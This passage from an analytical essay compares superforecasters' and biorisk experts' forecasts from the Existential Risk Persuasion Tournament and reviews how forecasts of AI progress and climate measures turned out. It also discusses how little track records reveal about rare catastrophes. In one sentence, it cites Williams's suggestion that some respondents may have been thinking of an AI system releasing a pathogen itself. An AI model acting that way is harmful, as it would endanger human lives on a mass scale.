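The Forecasting Research Institute had already compared generalists and specialists on a larger scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the biological estimates shown in the table. The figures in the last three rows are expected numbers of events, not probabilities.

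| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
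| Natural pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 100 for extinction from an engineered pathogen but by less than a factor of two for attacks that kill 1,000 people. They therefore disagreed more about how bad the worst case could be than about whether people would use biological weapons. The historical record provides the least evidence about the worst case.

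The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave a 10.25% chance to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, yet their median forecast for attacks that kill 100,000 people was zero. The different end dates explain some of the gap, and a laboratory accident could also cause the larger event. Williams suggests that some respondents didn't connect their overall estimates with the ways a catastrophe might happen, or were thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

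Counting only terrorists and other non-state attackers, the superforecasters expected 0.038 attacks by 2050 that kill at least 100,000 people, or about 0.14% a year over 28 years. The forecast predates capable chatbots, so it is closer to a baseline than to an estimate of today's risk.

The expert sample is poorly suited to testing whether familiarity with laboratory work improves forecasts. Eight of the 14 experts were graduate students, and only two listed synthetic biology or bioengineering as their field. Seven of the 14 completed the final survey, which supplied the estimates for extinction and for deaths of at least 10% of humanity. The institute had also recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating the sample as typical of biosecurity experts.

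In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. However, the discussion did not cover the most extreme biological questions.

The wording of a question may matter as much as who answers it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a related survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters. Even a small fraction of that effect would greatly change a probability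 such as 0.01%.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. These results cover the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

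Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. An analyst choosing between a superforecaster and a virologist would probably do better to ask several of each.

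Experts and superforecasters scored equally overall, but experts did better on AI. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts had given 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had thought this unlikely, with superforecasters giving it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

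Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

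AI experts have also made large forecasting errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The leaders of AI companies, who had the most inside access, forecast best. Todd concludes that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who stretched their six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well. These leaders can see unreleased models and partly control how fast progress happens, so their advantage doesn't necessarily come from better judgement. They also gain when investors expect rapid progress, and the same optimism would have been badly wrong if progress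 had stalled.

Todd's exercise is informal. It discusses forecasts that Todd chose and, in some cases, made, and it covers one period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who tends to expect a lot of progress. But the tournament's separate results on AI make the ranking more believable, and both superforecasters and biological experts made the same kind of mistake in the July 2025 survey about when AI would match virologists.

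### One habit that could explain both results

Superforecasters' forecasts were probably the closest of any group's to the result of Active Site's trial, but they were further off than AI experts' forecasts on AI progress. This is possibly because superforecasters tend to expect less change, which would have helped them in a trial where AI made little difference and hurt them when AI benchmarks rose quickly.

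The tournament's climate forecasts fit this explanation. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters predicted less growth than experts, as they had for AI, and so were closer.

If that habit explains the superforecasters' success on the trial, their success is weak evidence that they understand laboratory work. Their low estimates of misuse risk would be about right if AI continues to change little in practice, but too low if it starts to make a practical difference. An outside analyst who relies on superforecasters for the whole estimate unknowingly assumes that AI will continue to change little.

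### How little a good record reveals about rare events

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of their skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance this year and another gives it 3%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by about 0.0018, roughly a 45th of the gap between the classified market and the Good Judgment Project's best method. If it does happen, their scores are still close, at 1.99 and 1.88. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of every rare disaster and still become a superforecaster by doing well on questions about elections and exchange rates.

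The tournament's results don't help identify whom to trust on such questions either. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether this holds over eight years.

In a post on the tournament's AI forecasts, Hadshar notes that evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics. Evidence that this skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events is limited, and forecasting a catastrophic attack using AI may involve all three. Astral Codex Ten observes that the same uncertainty applies to AI forecasters.

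Participants who were better at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of catastrophe. This is a hint in the other direction, since some evidence links this ability to accuracy in short-range forecasts. But superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's opinions.

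Forecasting records are more useful for the parts of an estimate that can be checked. An analyst could take the pace of AI progress from people with a good record of forecasting AI, the difficulty of laboratory work from trials, and the link between the two from a survey such as Parry and colleagues'. In the rough formula above, replacing the respondents' 7% success rate for 2026 with a much more pessimistic 25% would about double the annual risk, from 0.34% to 0.7%. The middle half of the respondents' original risk estimates varied far more, by a factor of 200, and no forecasting record yet shows which end of that range is closer to the truth.
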